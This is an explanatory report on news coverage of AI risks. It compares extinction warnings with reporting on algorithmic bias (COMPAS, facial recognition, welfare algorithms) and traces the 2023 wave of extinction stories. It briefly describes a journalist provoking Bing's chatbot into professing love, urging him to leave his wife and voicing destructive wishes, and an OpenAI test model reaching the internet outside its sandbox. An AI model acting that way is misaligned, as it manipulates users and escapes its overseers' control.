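# Why AI extinction warnings have overshadowed algorithmic bias and environmental costs in the news, and whether they have

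## What the claim says and how it can be tested

The dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) described in the news include existential risk and existing harms. Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends human control of the future. Existing harms are damage done by AI systems already in use. The two that come up most often in arguments about the coverage are algorithmic bias and environmental costs. Algorithmic bias means that an automated system gives systematically worse results for some groups of people than for others, as when software that ranks job applicants marks women down. Environmental costs are the electricity, water, minerals and land used to build and run AI, and the emissions produced, much of it in data centres, which are large buildings full of the computers that run AI.

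Critics' usual claim is that extinction warnings dominate AI news and overshadow discrimination and environmental damage. Part of this claim is about quantity, and researchers can check that part once they have defined "dominate."

### Who makes the claim

Much of the criticism comes from researchers who study the harms of present systems. In February 2024 Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that the real threat lies in wrongful arrests, surveillance and routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. Bender later told the BBC that AI companies want people to worry about a machine that destroys humanity and "never mind the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation",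 in an interview excerpted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

Bender is criticising the companies there, and Hanna and Bender addressed their article to regulators and the public. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, directs the charge at journalism itself. According to Rasmus Nielsen's summary of Weiss-Blatt's work in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, some reporters emphasise extinction and so draw attention away from discrimination, inequality and AI's demand for energy and water.

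Several commentators made similar charges in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic set off a new round of extinction coverage, but they disagreed about what the coverage was hiding. Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, considered the environmental threat greater. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, pointed to data centres and military uses. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, listed fraud, child abuse images, copyright breaches and political deepfakes. Karl Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thought the neglected story was the collapse of public-interest regulation. A study that found many articles on deepfakes would therefore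 partly answer Ball but not Marx.

Opponents of AI regulation object to the same coverage for different reasons. Courtney Rozen (2026), in *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by 'fear-mongering playbook'*, reported that David Sacks, an outside technology adviser to President Trump, blamed public fear of AI on advocacy campaigns and the media. Sacks called the mood a panic in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), and Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026) applied the same word to the television networks. Jorge Bonilla (2026), writing for the conservative media monitor NewsBusters in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, suspected a campaign for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they govern.

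These critics make only the first half of the claim, that extinction coverage is excessive. Their complaint would stand even if newspapers reported bias and water use thoroughly. The second half, that existing harms get less attention, needs separate evidence. So does the distraction claim, the further idea that one kind of coverage reduces the other.

### Three meanings of "dominate"

A subject can dominate the news in volume, in prominence or in reach. Volume is the number of articles about it. Prominence is how visibly editors place those articles, for instance on a front page or at the top of a broadcast. Reach is how many people see them. Imagine a newspaper that publishes 48 articles on three AI subjects in one month:

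| Subject | Articles | On the front page | Average reads per article | Total reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased algorithms | 30 | 1 | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| Extinction warnings | 6 | 4 | 40,000 | 240,000 |
| Data centres | 12 | 2 | 35,000 | 420,000 |

In this newspaper, algorithmic bias has the most articles, extinction has the most prominent placement, and data centres have the most readers in total. It would therefore be accurate to say that extinction leads the coverage, judging by the front pages, or that bias does, judging by the archive. Extinction articles have the fewest readers in total but the most per article, so the ranking by readership also depends on the measure used.

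Some of the critics' evidence concerns prominence alone. Bonilla described AI fears as the shared top story of the ABC, NBC and CBS evening news in mid-September 2026. Leading all three newscasts is about as prominent as a subject can get, but one evening's coverage doesn't show how many reports the networks ran on bias or data centres that year. Ball's remark that predictions of doom or utopia will always get more clicks than sober accounts is about reach, and would need readership figures to support it.

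### How a story gets chosen

Very little of what happens becomes news. According to Zamith's *News Values*, a journalism course text, this is because journalists never hear of most events and think few of the rest are worth a story. A reporter who sees a story pitches it to an editor, usually in a few sentences, and the editor weighs it against the other stories available that day. The choice also depends a good deal on rank, and *What is news?* (Harcup and O'Neill, 2016) cites research on newsrooms where the judgement of powerful journalists prevails over that of their colleagues. Luck plays a part too, such as when a planned story falls through at the last minute and an editor revives a discarded one.

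Editors want a dated event, such as a resignation, an open letter, a court ruling or the release of a study, that gives them a reason to run a story today instead of next month. Journalists call this a news peg. Slow processes seldom supply one. *The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965) gives the example of a dam, whose construction goes unnoticed until the inauguration. Similarly, a data centre's water use may climb for years before a council vote or a company's annual figures give reporters a peg.

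Galtung and Ruge observed that a story about a person needs only one interview, while a story about a social structure takes many interviews and a body of data. Harcup and O'Neill cite work by the media scholar Sigurd Allern, who proposed that costly stories are less likely to appear and that hard-pressed journalists favour material that is already partly prepared, such as a good press release. By this standard, an extinction warning from a named researcher is cheap to cover. Testing a hiring tool is expensive for a newspaper, unless a university has already run the test and sends out a summary.

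Harcup and O'Neill cite a study of the five largest Dutch newspapers in which audience clicks affected what editors selected, and a study of more than 300 American editors that supports this finding. Horváthová (2025), in *SCI-FI-PILLED MALE MYTH-MAKING*, a dissertation on existential risk in the British press, adds that pressure from readership figures can push journalists towards fear and novelty. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Ryan Heath, formerly of the news site Axios, said he was not surprised that the negative scenario gets more clicks. A taste for bad news helps to explain why threatening AI stories might get more attention than cheerful ones, but it doesn't explain why extinction would get more attention than discrimination, since stories about wrongful arrests, for example, are also negative.

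### News values and three AI stories

Journalists often struggle to say why something is news, so media scholars have tried to identify the criteria. A news value is a property of an event, such as novelty, conflict or bad consequences, that makes journalists more likely to report it.

Galtung and Ruge's list of 12 factors is the classic one. They compared the world to many radio stations broadcasting at once and asked which signals would make a listener turning the dial stop. They argued that an event is more likely to become news if it unfolds in the time between two editions, is large, has a clear meaning, feels close or relevant to the audience, fits what people expect and yet is rare or surprising, continues a running story, or balances the day's mix of news. Four more factors apply at least in the "northwestern corner of the world": the event involves elite nations, involves elite people,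 can be attributed to individuals rather than social forces, or has negative consequences.

An event gets one point for each factor, and the higher its total, the more likely it is to become news and make headlines. A high score on one factor can also make up for a low score on another, so an accident with nobody to blame has to be worse than a scandal to get into the paper. If the threshold were six points, an event could reach it in 924 ways, and Galtung and Ruge thought this variety might be why the public does not notice the factors. They tested some of their hypotheses on 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers about crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus, but they did not observe journalists choosing stories.

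In *What Is News?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2001) tested the list on three British national dailies and proposed ten new values. In a later study, they coded 711 leading page stories from ten British newspapers in November 2014. They found bad news in 442 and surprise in 345, and expanded the list to 15 values.

Three typical AI stories can be checked against that longer list. In the first, a researcher leaves an AI company and warns that AI could wipe out humanity. In the second, an audit finds that a hiring tool used by large employers ranks women below equally qualified men. In the third, a big technology company's data centre draws water from a dry town's supply. "Yes" means that almost any version of the story has the value, and "possible" means that whether it does depends on the details.

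| News value | Extinction warning | Biased hiring tool | Data centre's water use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Bad news | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conflict | Yes | Possible | Possible |
| Surprise | Yes | Possible | Possible |
| Striking pictures or sound | Possible | No | Yes |
| Shareability | Yes | Possible | Possible |
| Entertainment | Possible | No | No |
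| Drama | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Follow-up to earlier news | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Power elite | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relevance to the audience | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Magnitude | Yes | Possible | Possible |
| Celebrity | Possible | No | No |
| Good news | No | No | No |
| Outlet's own agenda | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The warning has seven clear values and the other two stories have three each. Another coder could reasonably score several entries differently, and small changes in the facts would change more of them. The hiring story would gain conflict and drama if rejected applicants sued, and exclusivity if the newspaper had carried out the audit itself. The warning's magnitude is harder to match, since no hiring tool threatens everyone alive. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, told Ball that statements like the September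 warnings always get huge coverage because they tap into primal fears.

Extinction warnings have a different advantage under Galtung and Ruge's older list. A reporter cannot cover extinction itself as an event, but can cover a named person saying something alarming on a particular day, which suits the daily news cycle. The hiring tool and the data centre are closer to the structural subjects that Galtung and Ruge expected newspapers to neglect, at least until a plaintiff or an angry resident comes forward.

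All this concerns the prominence of stories more than their number. A score is a guess at how likely one event is to be covered, and how prominently. The number of articles also depends on how many such events there are, and lawsuits, audits and planning disputes may be far more common than resignations by worried researchers. Editors could usually choose extinction warnings over other stories for the front page, and the warnings could still make up a small share of AI news. The largest published count found more articles on bias than on existential risk.

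### What researchers measure, and what a count leaves out

Critics care about coverage because it may affect public opinion. Agenda-setting is the influence of news on which issues the public thinks important. Horváthová cites a 1972 study by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw for the idea that audiences judge an issue's importance partly by the amount and placement of its coverage. Showing this effect requires surveys of the public as well as data on news coverage.

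Framing means selecting some aspects of an issue to suggest a cause, a judgement or a remedy. Ball gives the example of an OpenAI model that got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test that engineers meant to confine to a sealed environment. In many reports, the model had "gone rogue", which makes the machine the cause. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell instead attributed the incident to the company, whose engineers had turned off safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The first frame suggests a technology beyond control and the second suggests poor security, but a count of stories about the incident would not distinguish between them.

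This kind of counting is called content analysis. Researchers choose outlets and dates, collect a sample of articles, define categories, sort each article into them and count the results. Harcup and O'Neill both read all 711 stories in their sample and discussed every disagreement, but they acknowledged that the coding remained subjective.

How a study categorizes harms limits what it can show about coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news articles stress tangible social harms more than research papers do, but one of its categories combines socioeconomic and environmental harms, so the total for that category doesn't show how much attention water use receives. Search terms can also miss relevant articles or return misleading ones. A report on a man jailed after a false facial-recognition match may not contain the word "bias". A search for "extinction"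 and "AI" could well return Ball's and Lennard's articles, which attack the warnings.

The result also depends on whether extinction coverage is measured as a share of all AI coverage or only of coverage of AI's dangers. Nielsen describes a 2018 Reuters Institute study in which nearly 60% of British news articles on AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. If that pattern holds, extinction could take up a large share of the coverage of AI's dangers but a small share of AI coverage as a whole.

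Even a careful count covers only published stories, not rejected pitches, so it cannot show whether an extinction story replaced one about bias or one about an unrelated subject. Harcup and O'Neill acknowledge that coders also cannot easily separate the reasons for choosing an event from the way a journalist wrote it up. A story may seem surprising because the event was surprising or because the reporter made it seem so. Nor can a count establish how much coverage a danger deserves, because that depends on how likely and how bad the danger is, which the two sides dispute.

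## Algorithmic bias in the news, 2016 to 2026

Before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, newspapers treated AI mainly as a business story. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets and tied nearly 60% of the articles to industry products and announcements. The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). People from industry made up 33% of the sources, nearly twice the share from academia and six times the share from government, and most of them were chief executives or other senior managers. Nielsen describes the 33% as a share of individual sources, while the institute describes it as a share of articles. Elon Musk appeared in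 12% of the articles.

Algorithmic bias already appeared in this coverage, but unevenly. Left-leaning outlets stressed ethics, including discrimination and privacy, while right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics. Any count of bias stories therefore depends on which newspapers are sampled.

*News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) reported a similar pattern in Canadian newspapers from 2012 to 2021. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the techniques behind current AI and founder of the Mila research institute, appeared in 344 articles. The most cited critic, the physicist Stephen Hawking, had only 71 mentions, and social scientists were conspicuously absent. One journalist thought it obvious that the best person to ask about AI was someone who makes it. *Freezing out*, a journal article by the same researchers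 (2023), called AI in the established press a "cold controversy", meaning roughly a subject that gets little public argument despite offering plenty to argue about.

Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Critics were scarce in Canadian newspapers, and the most visible one was known for talking about extinction rather than discrimination. But 71 mentions in ten years is very few, and the coverage in those years was mostly good news about the industry.

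### ProPublica's test of a risk score

Reporters who wanted a critical story about an algorithm often had to produce the evidence themselves. In May 2016 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, did this for COMPAS, a program that courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. Northpointe, the company that sold it, calculated scores from 1 to 10 using 137 questions, which covered topics such as criminal record, friends' drug use and whether a parent had been to prison, but not race.

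ProPublica's *Machine Bias* opens with two people arrested for petty theft in Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and black, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter from the street. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted tools and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. An algorithm scored Borden's risk of reoffending at 8 and Prater's at 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for another theft.

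Most of ProPublica's work went into finding out whether the two cases were typical, and *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the steps. The reporters used Florida's strong open-records laws to obtain two years of scores from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, covering 18,610 people. They dropped anyone scored at parole or another later stage, which left 11,757 people.

To check whether the predictions had come true, the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They added jail and prison records because people have less opportunity to reoffend while in prison. They checked 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75%.

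They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, in line with Northpointe's guide, and ignored traffic tickets and missed court dates. They had two years of data for 7,214 people. They treated a score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labelled medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
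| Share of reoffenders with a low score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Share of people with a medium or high score who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. After the reporters adjusted for criminal history, later offences, age and gender, black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score.

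In 2006 Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army had already found a similar imbalance in a different risk tool, in a study of 532 men on a work-release programme. ProPublica borrowed his method of tabulating errors, applied it to a far larger sample and one of the most widely used tools in the country, and presented pairs of defendants whom readers could compare.

### Why both sides could be right

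In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the finding of racial bias. It pointed out that among people who received a medium or high score, about 60% in each racial group went on to reoffend, a property statisticians call predictive parity. Anthony Flores, Christopher Lowenkamp and Kristin Bechtel reanalysed ProPublica's data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race, according to CJI, the criminal justice institute where Bechtel worked.

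ProPublica replied that the tool looks different to a defendant. A judge wants to know how often people with high scores reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway. That chance was 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. By this standard, a fair tool would make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups, which statisticians call error rate balance.

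Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an imperfect score cannot have both properties if one group reoffends more than the other. The proof uses one equation:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, or false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who are not flagged. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ.

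In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. A hypothetical tool is applied to 1,000 people from each group at those rates. In both groups, it flags two thirds of future reoffenders, and two thirds of the people it flags will reoffend. Among the black defendants, the tool correctly flags 340 of the 510 reoffenders and wrongly flags 170 of the 490 non-reoffenders (35%). Among the white defendants, it correctly flags 260 of the 390 reoffenders and wrongly flags 130 of the 610 non-reoffenders (21%). A flag is equally reliable for both groups, but a black defendant who will not reoffend is much more likely to get one.

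Four groups of researchers reached this conclusion independently, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had hoped to repair the tool, but instead proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. But then 69% of flagged black defendants reoffended, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants, so the same flag implied a higher risk of reoffending for black defendants.

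The mathematics doesn't settle which property a court should prefer. It also can't show whether the 51% and 39% figures are accurate, because they measure arrests. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap comes from policing. ProPublica flatly called the software biased against black people in its subheading, taking one side of a question about definitions that most readers would not have known existed.

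The argument then became news. Academics and a Washington Post blog joined in, and Wisconsin's supreme court cited the controversy when it upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing, according to The Washington Post (2016). Broward County officials said they had not changed how they used the scores.

### Faces, benefits and a departure from Google

Universities produced some of the evidence for later stories. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time and darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time.

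In June 2020, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times on an individual victim of face-recognition software, which the *Gender Shades* audit had lacked. Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a black man, outside his home that January, in front of his family. The software had matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry image of a shoplifter, and police held him for about 30 hours. *Gender Shades* cannot explain that mistake, because matching a face to a database is a different task from guessing gender. But anyone who had read about the audit would have understood the arrest as an example of the same problem.

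The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had far more victims. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded back money they could not repay. Reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws pursued the story from 2018, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. To choose whom to investigate, the authority had used a risk-scoring model that treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) credits investigative journalists with helping to expose both this scandal and COMPAS.

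A count of news articles about algorithmic bias could miss most of the coverage of the Dutch case, one of the most serious cases of algorithmic discrimination in Europe. Much of the reporting concerned harsh laws, unanswered letters and officials who withheld documents, and an article about a bankrupt family might never mention an algorithm. Most of the coverage was also in Dutch, whereas Allaham and colleagues collected articles in English.

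In December 2020 Gebru, who by then helped to lead Google's research on AI ethics, announced that the company had fired her. Google maintained that she had resigned. They had disagreed over a paper she had written with Emily Bender and others. Google wanted its employees to withdraw the paper or remove their names from it. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, warned that language models, the programs behind chatbots, absorb prejudice from the web pages used to train them. It also discussed the energy used in training, and argued that readers mistake fluent text for understanding. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together by probability without reference to what they mean.

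The dispute was an easier news story than the heavily referenced paper because it involved a famous company and a named researcher who was willing to talk. Karen Hao, then at MIT Technology Review, described the coverage on Bender and Alex Hanna's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, in the 2024 episode *How LLMs Are Breaking the News*. She recalled that the New York Times, Bloomberg and VentureBeat had already covered the departure, with many references to the paper, before she asked what it said. She got a copy from Bender and published a summary in less than a day. Hao had half expected something damning, but found evidence-based statements about problems that specialists already knew. Her account fits the common view that the personnel dispute got more attention than the research, though it is one reporter's memory and not a count of articles.

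### What a bias story costs

The COMPAS investigation was possible because a public body held the scores and state law required it to release them. A private employer doesn't have to release the applications it rejected. Even with the data, a newsroom needs someone who can match tens of thousands of records and run a regression, and an editor willing to wait for the result. It needs people like Borden or Williams who will let it print their names next to an arrest. It also needs to be sure of its case, because a company accused of discrimination may sue. Northpointe disputed ProPublica's analysis in a letter before publication and released a longer rebuttal afterwards.

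An extinction warning takes less work to report because the reporter does not have to show that AI could kill everyone, only that a qualified person thinks so. ProPublica could have run "Expert fears court software may be biased," but that would have been a much weaker story than the one it published with the error rates.

Newsrooms have also had less money for time-consuming reporting. J. Scott Brennen, lead author of the 2018 British study, told the Oxford Internet Institute that AI coverage was developing amid cuts to specialist science and technology reporting. By March 2024 Hao was talking to other journalists every week about whether they would still have jobs in a few years and get to do deep investigations.

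The cost of original investigations explains why they are rare better than it explains how often bias appears in the news. Once ProPublica had published its COMPAS investigation, any reporter could mention the example for free in many articles about AI and the law. A few expensive investigations can therefore lead to many brief mentions, and a content analysis that counts mentions will record both.

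### Lawsuits, welfare systems and a second meaning of "bias"

Lawsuits have made hiring software easier to cover. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a black man over 40, sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to process job applications. Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs through it without success, and alleged discrimination by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned, so the group could be enormous. In January 2026 two applicants sued Eightfold AI, another supplier, over scores they had no chance to see or correct. Their complaint is mainly about secrecy, and coders classifying news coverage might disagree about whether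 it belongs under bias.

A court case has a date, a plaintiff and public documents, and American law generally protects fair and accurate reports of what those documents contain. This removes much of the expense and some of the legal risk of reporting on algorithmic bias. But a reporter who covers a hearing learns what Mobley alleges, not how often Workday's tools are wrong about older applicants.

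Reporting on welfare algorithms still requires the older work of obtaining code, data and internal documents. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom based in the Netherlands, spent about two years seeking the code and data behind European fraud-detection systems before it published an analysis of Rotterdam's system with Wired in 2023. In December 2024 the Guardian reported on an internal British assessment in which officials found that software used to vet claims for advance benefit payments selected people for investigation unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained the document through a freedom of information request.

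In June 2025 Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw described Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. An early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality too often. Officials corrected the training data, but in a pilot the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often instead, and the city abandoned it. This is close to the problem that Chouldechova and the other researchers described in 2016, but no one was obviously at fault and there was no single victim, and the story is harder to fit in a headline than Borden's case.

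Meanwhile politicians and commentators, mainly on the right, were using "bias" to mean chatbots favouring one side in politics, not unfairness in who gets bail or a job interview. In February 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after it produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that agencies buy to meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". A search for articles containing "AI" and "bias" will find both subjects, and articles about political bias have probably become a good deal more common in the results since 2024.

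### Has the coverage grown?

News coverage of algorithmic bias almost certainly grew in the years up to 2021. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used software to search 3,098 articles published in the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo between January 2010 and May 2021 for four kinds of risk. References to these risks became more frequent over the decade. Bias was the most common, appearing in 931 articles, followed by surveillance in 756, cybercrime and cyberwar in 621, and disinformation in 279.

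Those 931 articles were not all about bias, because the software searched for words such as "discrimination", "racism" and "sexism". Of the matches, 155 came from a group of articles about robots in culture, including pieces on novels and art. Extinction and environmental costs were not among the four risks, so the study can't be used to compare coverage of bias with coverage of either. The New York Times and the Guardian also lean left, and the 2018 British study found that left-leaning outlets emphasized discrimination more.

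Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) provide the more useful comparison in *Disappointment or hype?*. Their coders read 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in the year to June 2022. A quarter of the articles raised bias, marginalisation or inequality. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, although a broader category for unforeseen risks or a "run-away train" appeared in 9%. Shortly before ChatGPT's release, three of America's most influential newspapers were therefore mentioning bias far more often than extinction. The people who campaign about such harms were less visible. Activists were sources in eight articles, compared with 155 for people from companies.

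The 25% found by Vicsek and colleagues is lower than the 30% in Nguyen and Hekman's sample, but this doesn't show a decline. The two studies covered different newspapers, and human coders reading for a topic will reject many articles that a keyword search accepts.

There is less evidence for the years after 2022. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found more tension and uncertainty in the coverage than the usual complaint about hype implies, but its co-author João Magalhães still thought journalists should have given more space to people who oppose the way companies are introducing AI. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* found that the New York Times still centered its AI coverage on technology companies. Neither tracks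 coverage of algorithmic bias over time. The count by Allaham and colleagues includes discrimination, but it begins in 2022, so it cannot be compared with the years after "Machine Bias". There seems to be no published series that measures this coverage with one method from 2016 to 2026.

Changes in total AI coverage also make it harder to tell whether bias has been overshadowed, because the share of AI articles that mention bias can fall while the number rises. In the three newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues followed, total AI coverage rose from 2016 to a peak in 2019, fell, and then surged in 2023. If the number of AI articles grew tenfold while the share that mentioned bias dropped from 25% to 10%, four times as many articles would mention bias as before.

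## How extinction warnings reached the front page in 2023

In the year to June 2022, three leading American newspapers hardly mentioned AI as a possible threat to humanity's existence. In June 2023, Time magazine put the words "The End of Humanity" on its cover.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone with an internet connection could use it for free, so reporters no longer needed a company demonstration or a leaked document to write about AI. Editors wanted these stories fast. In February 2023 Time ran a cover story on the new chatbots. Chow and Perrigo, who wrote it, told newsletter subscribers in *The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything* that the editor-in-chief had asked for the story only the week before. The cover story also said self-improving AI could "wipe out humanity". Nirit Weiss-Blatt highlighted that line in Techdirt's *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines?*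 and correctly predicted that the panic had not yet peaked.

### A chatbot called Sydney

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Only a small group of testers could use it, many of them journalists. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, liked it so much at first that he gave up Google.

A week later Roose (2023), in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, described a two-hour conversation with the chatbot on the evening of Valentine's Day. He asked for its name and its operating rules. Then he brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the personality people hide, and pressed the chatbot to describe its own. It answered that if it had one, it would want to be free, powerful and alive. After about an hour, it said its name was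 Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it, told Roose it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

Roose interviewed Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, on Wednesday, and the Times published the column and the full transcript the next day. The product's launch made the story timely. The reporting took an evening and an interview, most of the best quotations came from the chatbot, and other reporters could try the same thing. GBH (2023), a Boston public broadcaster, carried an NPR story about another tester, the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien, whom the chatbot had compared to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. NPR's own staff also had strange conversations with it. In Britain, the Daily Star's front page read "Attack of the psycho chatbot".

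Roose acknowledged that he had deliberately pushed the chatbot, that it worked by predicting the next words, and that it could not do any of the destructive things it described. He said it might have been drawing on science fiction about an AI that seduces a human. But he also wrote of a "foreboding feeling" that AI had crossed a threshold, and said he had trouble sleeping.

The column was mainly about an unnerving product, not extinction. It came closest to the subject of extinction when Roose asked the chatbot how far its "shadow self" would go. The chatbot produced a message about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, which a safety filter deleted. Despite Roose's comments about next-word prediction, the column could make it easier for readers new to AI to imagine a machine with dangerous wishes of its own.

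### Two open letters, a resignation and a magazine cover

The next big story was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It asked laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter was dated 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release. A week later, Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 1,100 others had signed it. The total passed 30,000 within a year, according to the institute's own retrospective, Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024).

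The letter's release gave reporters a news event, and the famous signatories made it a big story. Reporters had the complete text, a list of people to call and a demand simple enough for a headline. Fortune also reported the signatories' other proposals, such as liability for harm caused by AI and more public money for safety research, and noted that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. Experts were willing to talk. *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a web page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, lists five interviews its researchers gave about the letter, three of them to the BBC.

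The letter warned about propaganda and lost jobs as well as losing control of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, was blunter. In a Time essay the same month, he argued that governments should shut down advanced AI development altogether because otherwise everyone would die. The essay came up at a White House press briefing, according to Jacobs (2023), in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*. A magazine can publish an outside essay without doing any reporting, but this one gave other newsrooms something to report.

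On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped to invent the methods behind modern chatbots, had left Google. Journalists often call him the "godfather of AI". A resignation is an especially good occasion for a news story because it suggests that the person's concerns are sincere. Cade Metz of the Times interviewed Hinton in Toronto, and other newsrooms could write the story from his article. Fortune (2023) did so the same day, leading with Hinton's regrets about his life's work and his fear that "bad actors" would misuse AI. That fear was not about extinction, although Hinton also worried that machines would become cleverer than humans sooner than he had once expected.

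Small distortions appeared as the story spread. Hinton objected on Twitter that the Times had implied he left Google in order to criticise it. Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) reproduced the tweet, in which he explained that he wanted to discuss the dangers without considering the effect on the company. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction quoted him as later saying he was "just correcting a nuance". A day after the Times story, DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) attributed to Hinton the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity". That wording is from the pause letter, which Hinton had not signed.

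Then, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, issued a 22-word statement. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. They included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). The single sentence also let the signatories endorse the same statement even though they did not all agree on what the threat was or how to stop it.

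The statement took very little work to report because it contained no mechanism, probability or date for a reporter to check. Reporters only had to verify who had signed. The New York Times headline, "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn", covers most of what there was to report. Critics also received coverage. The linguist Emily Bender tweeted that the industry was warning of a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quoted her within days.

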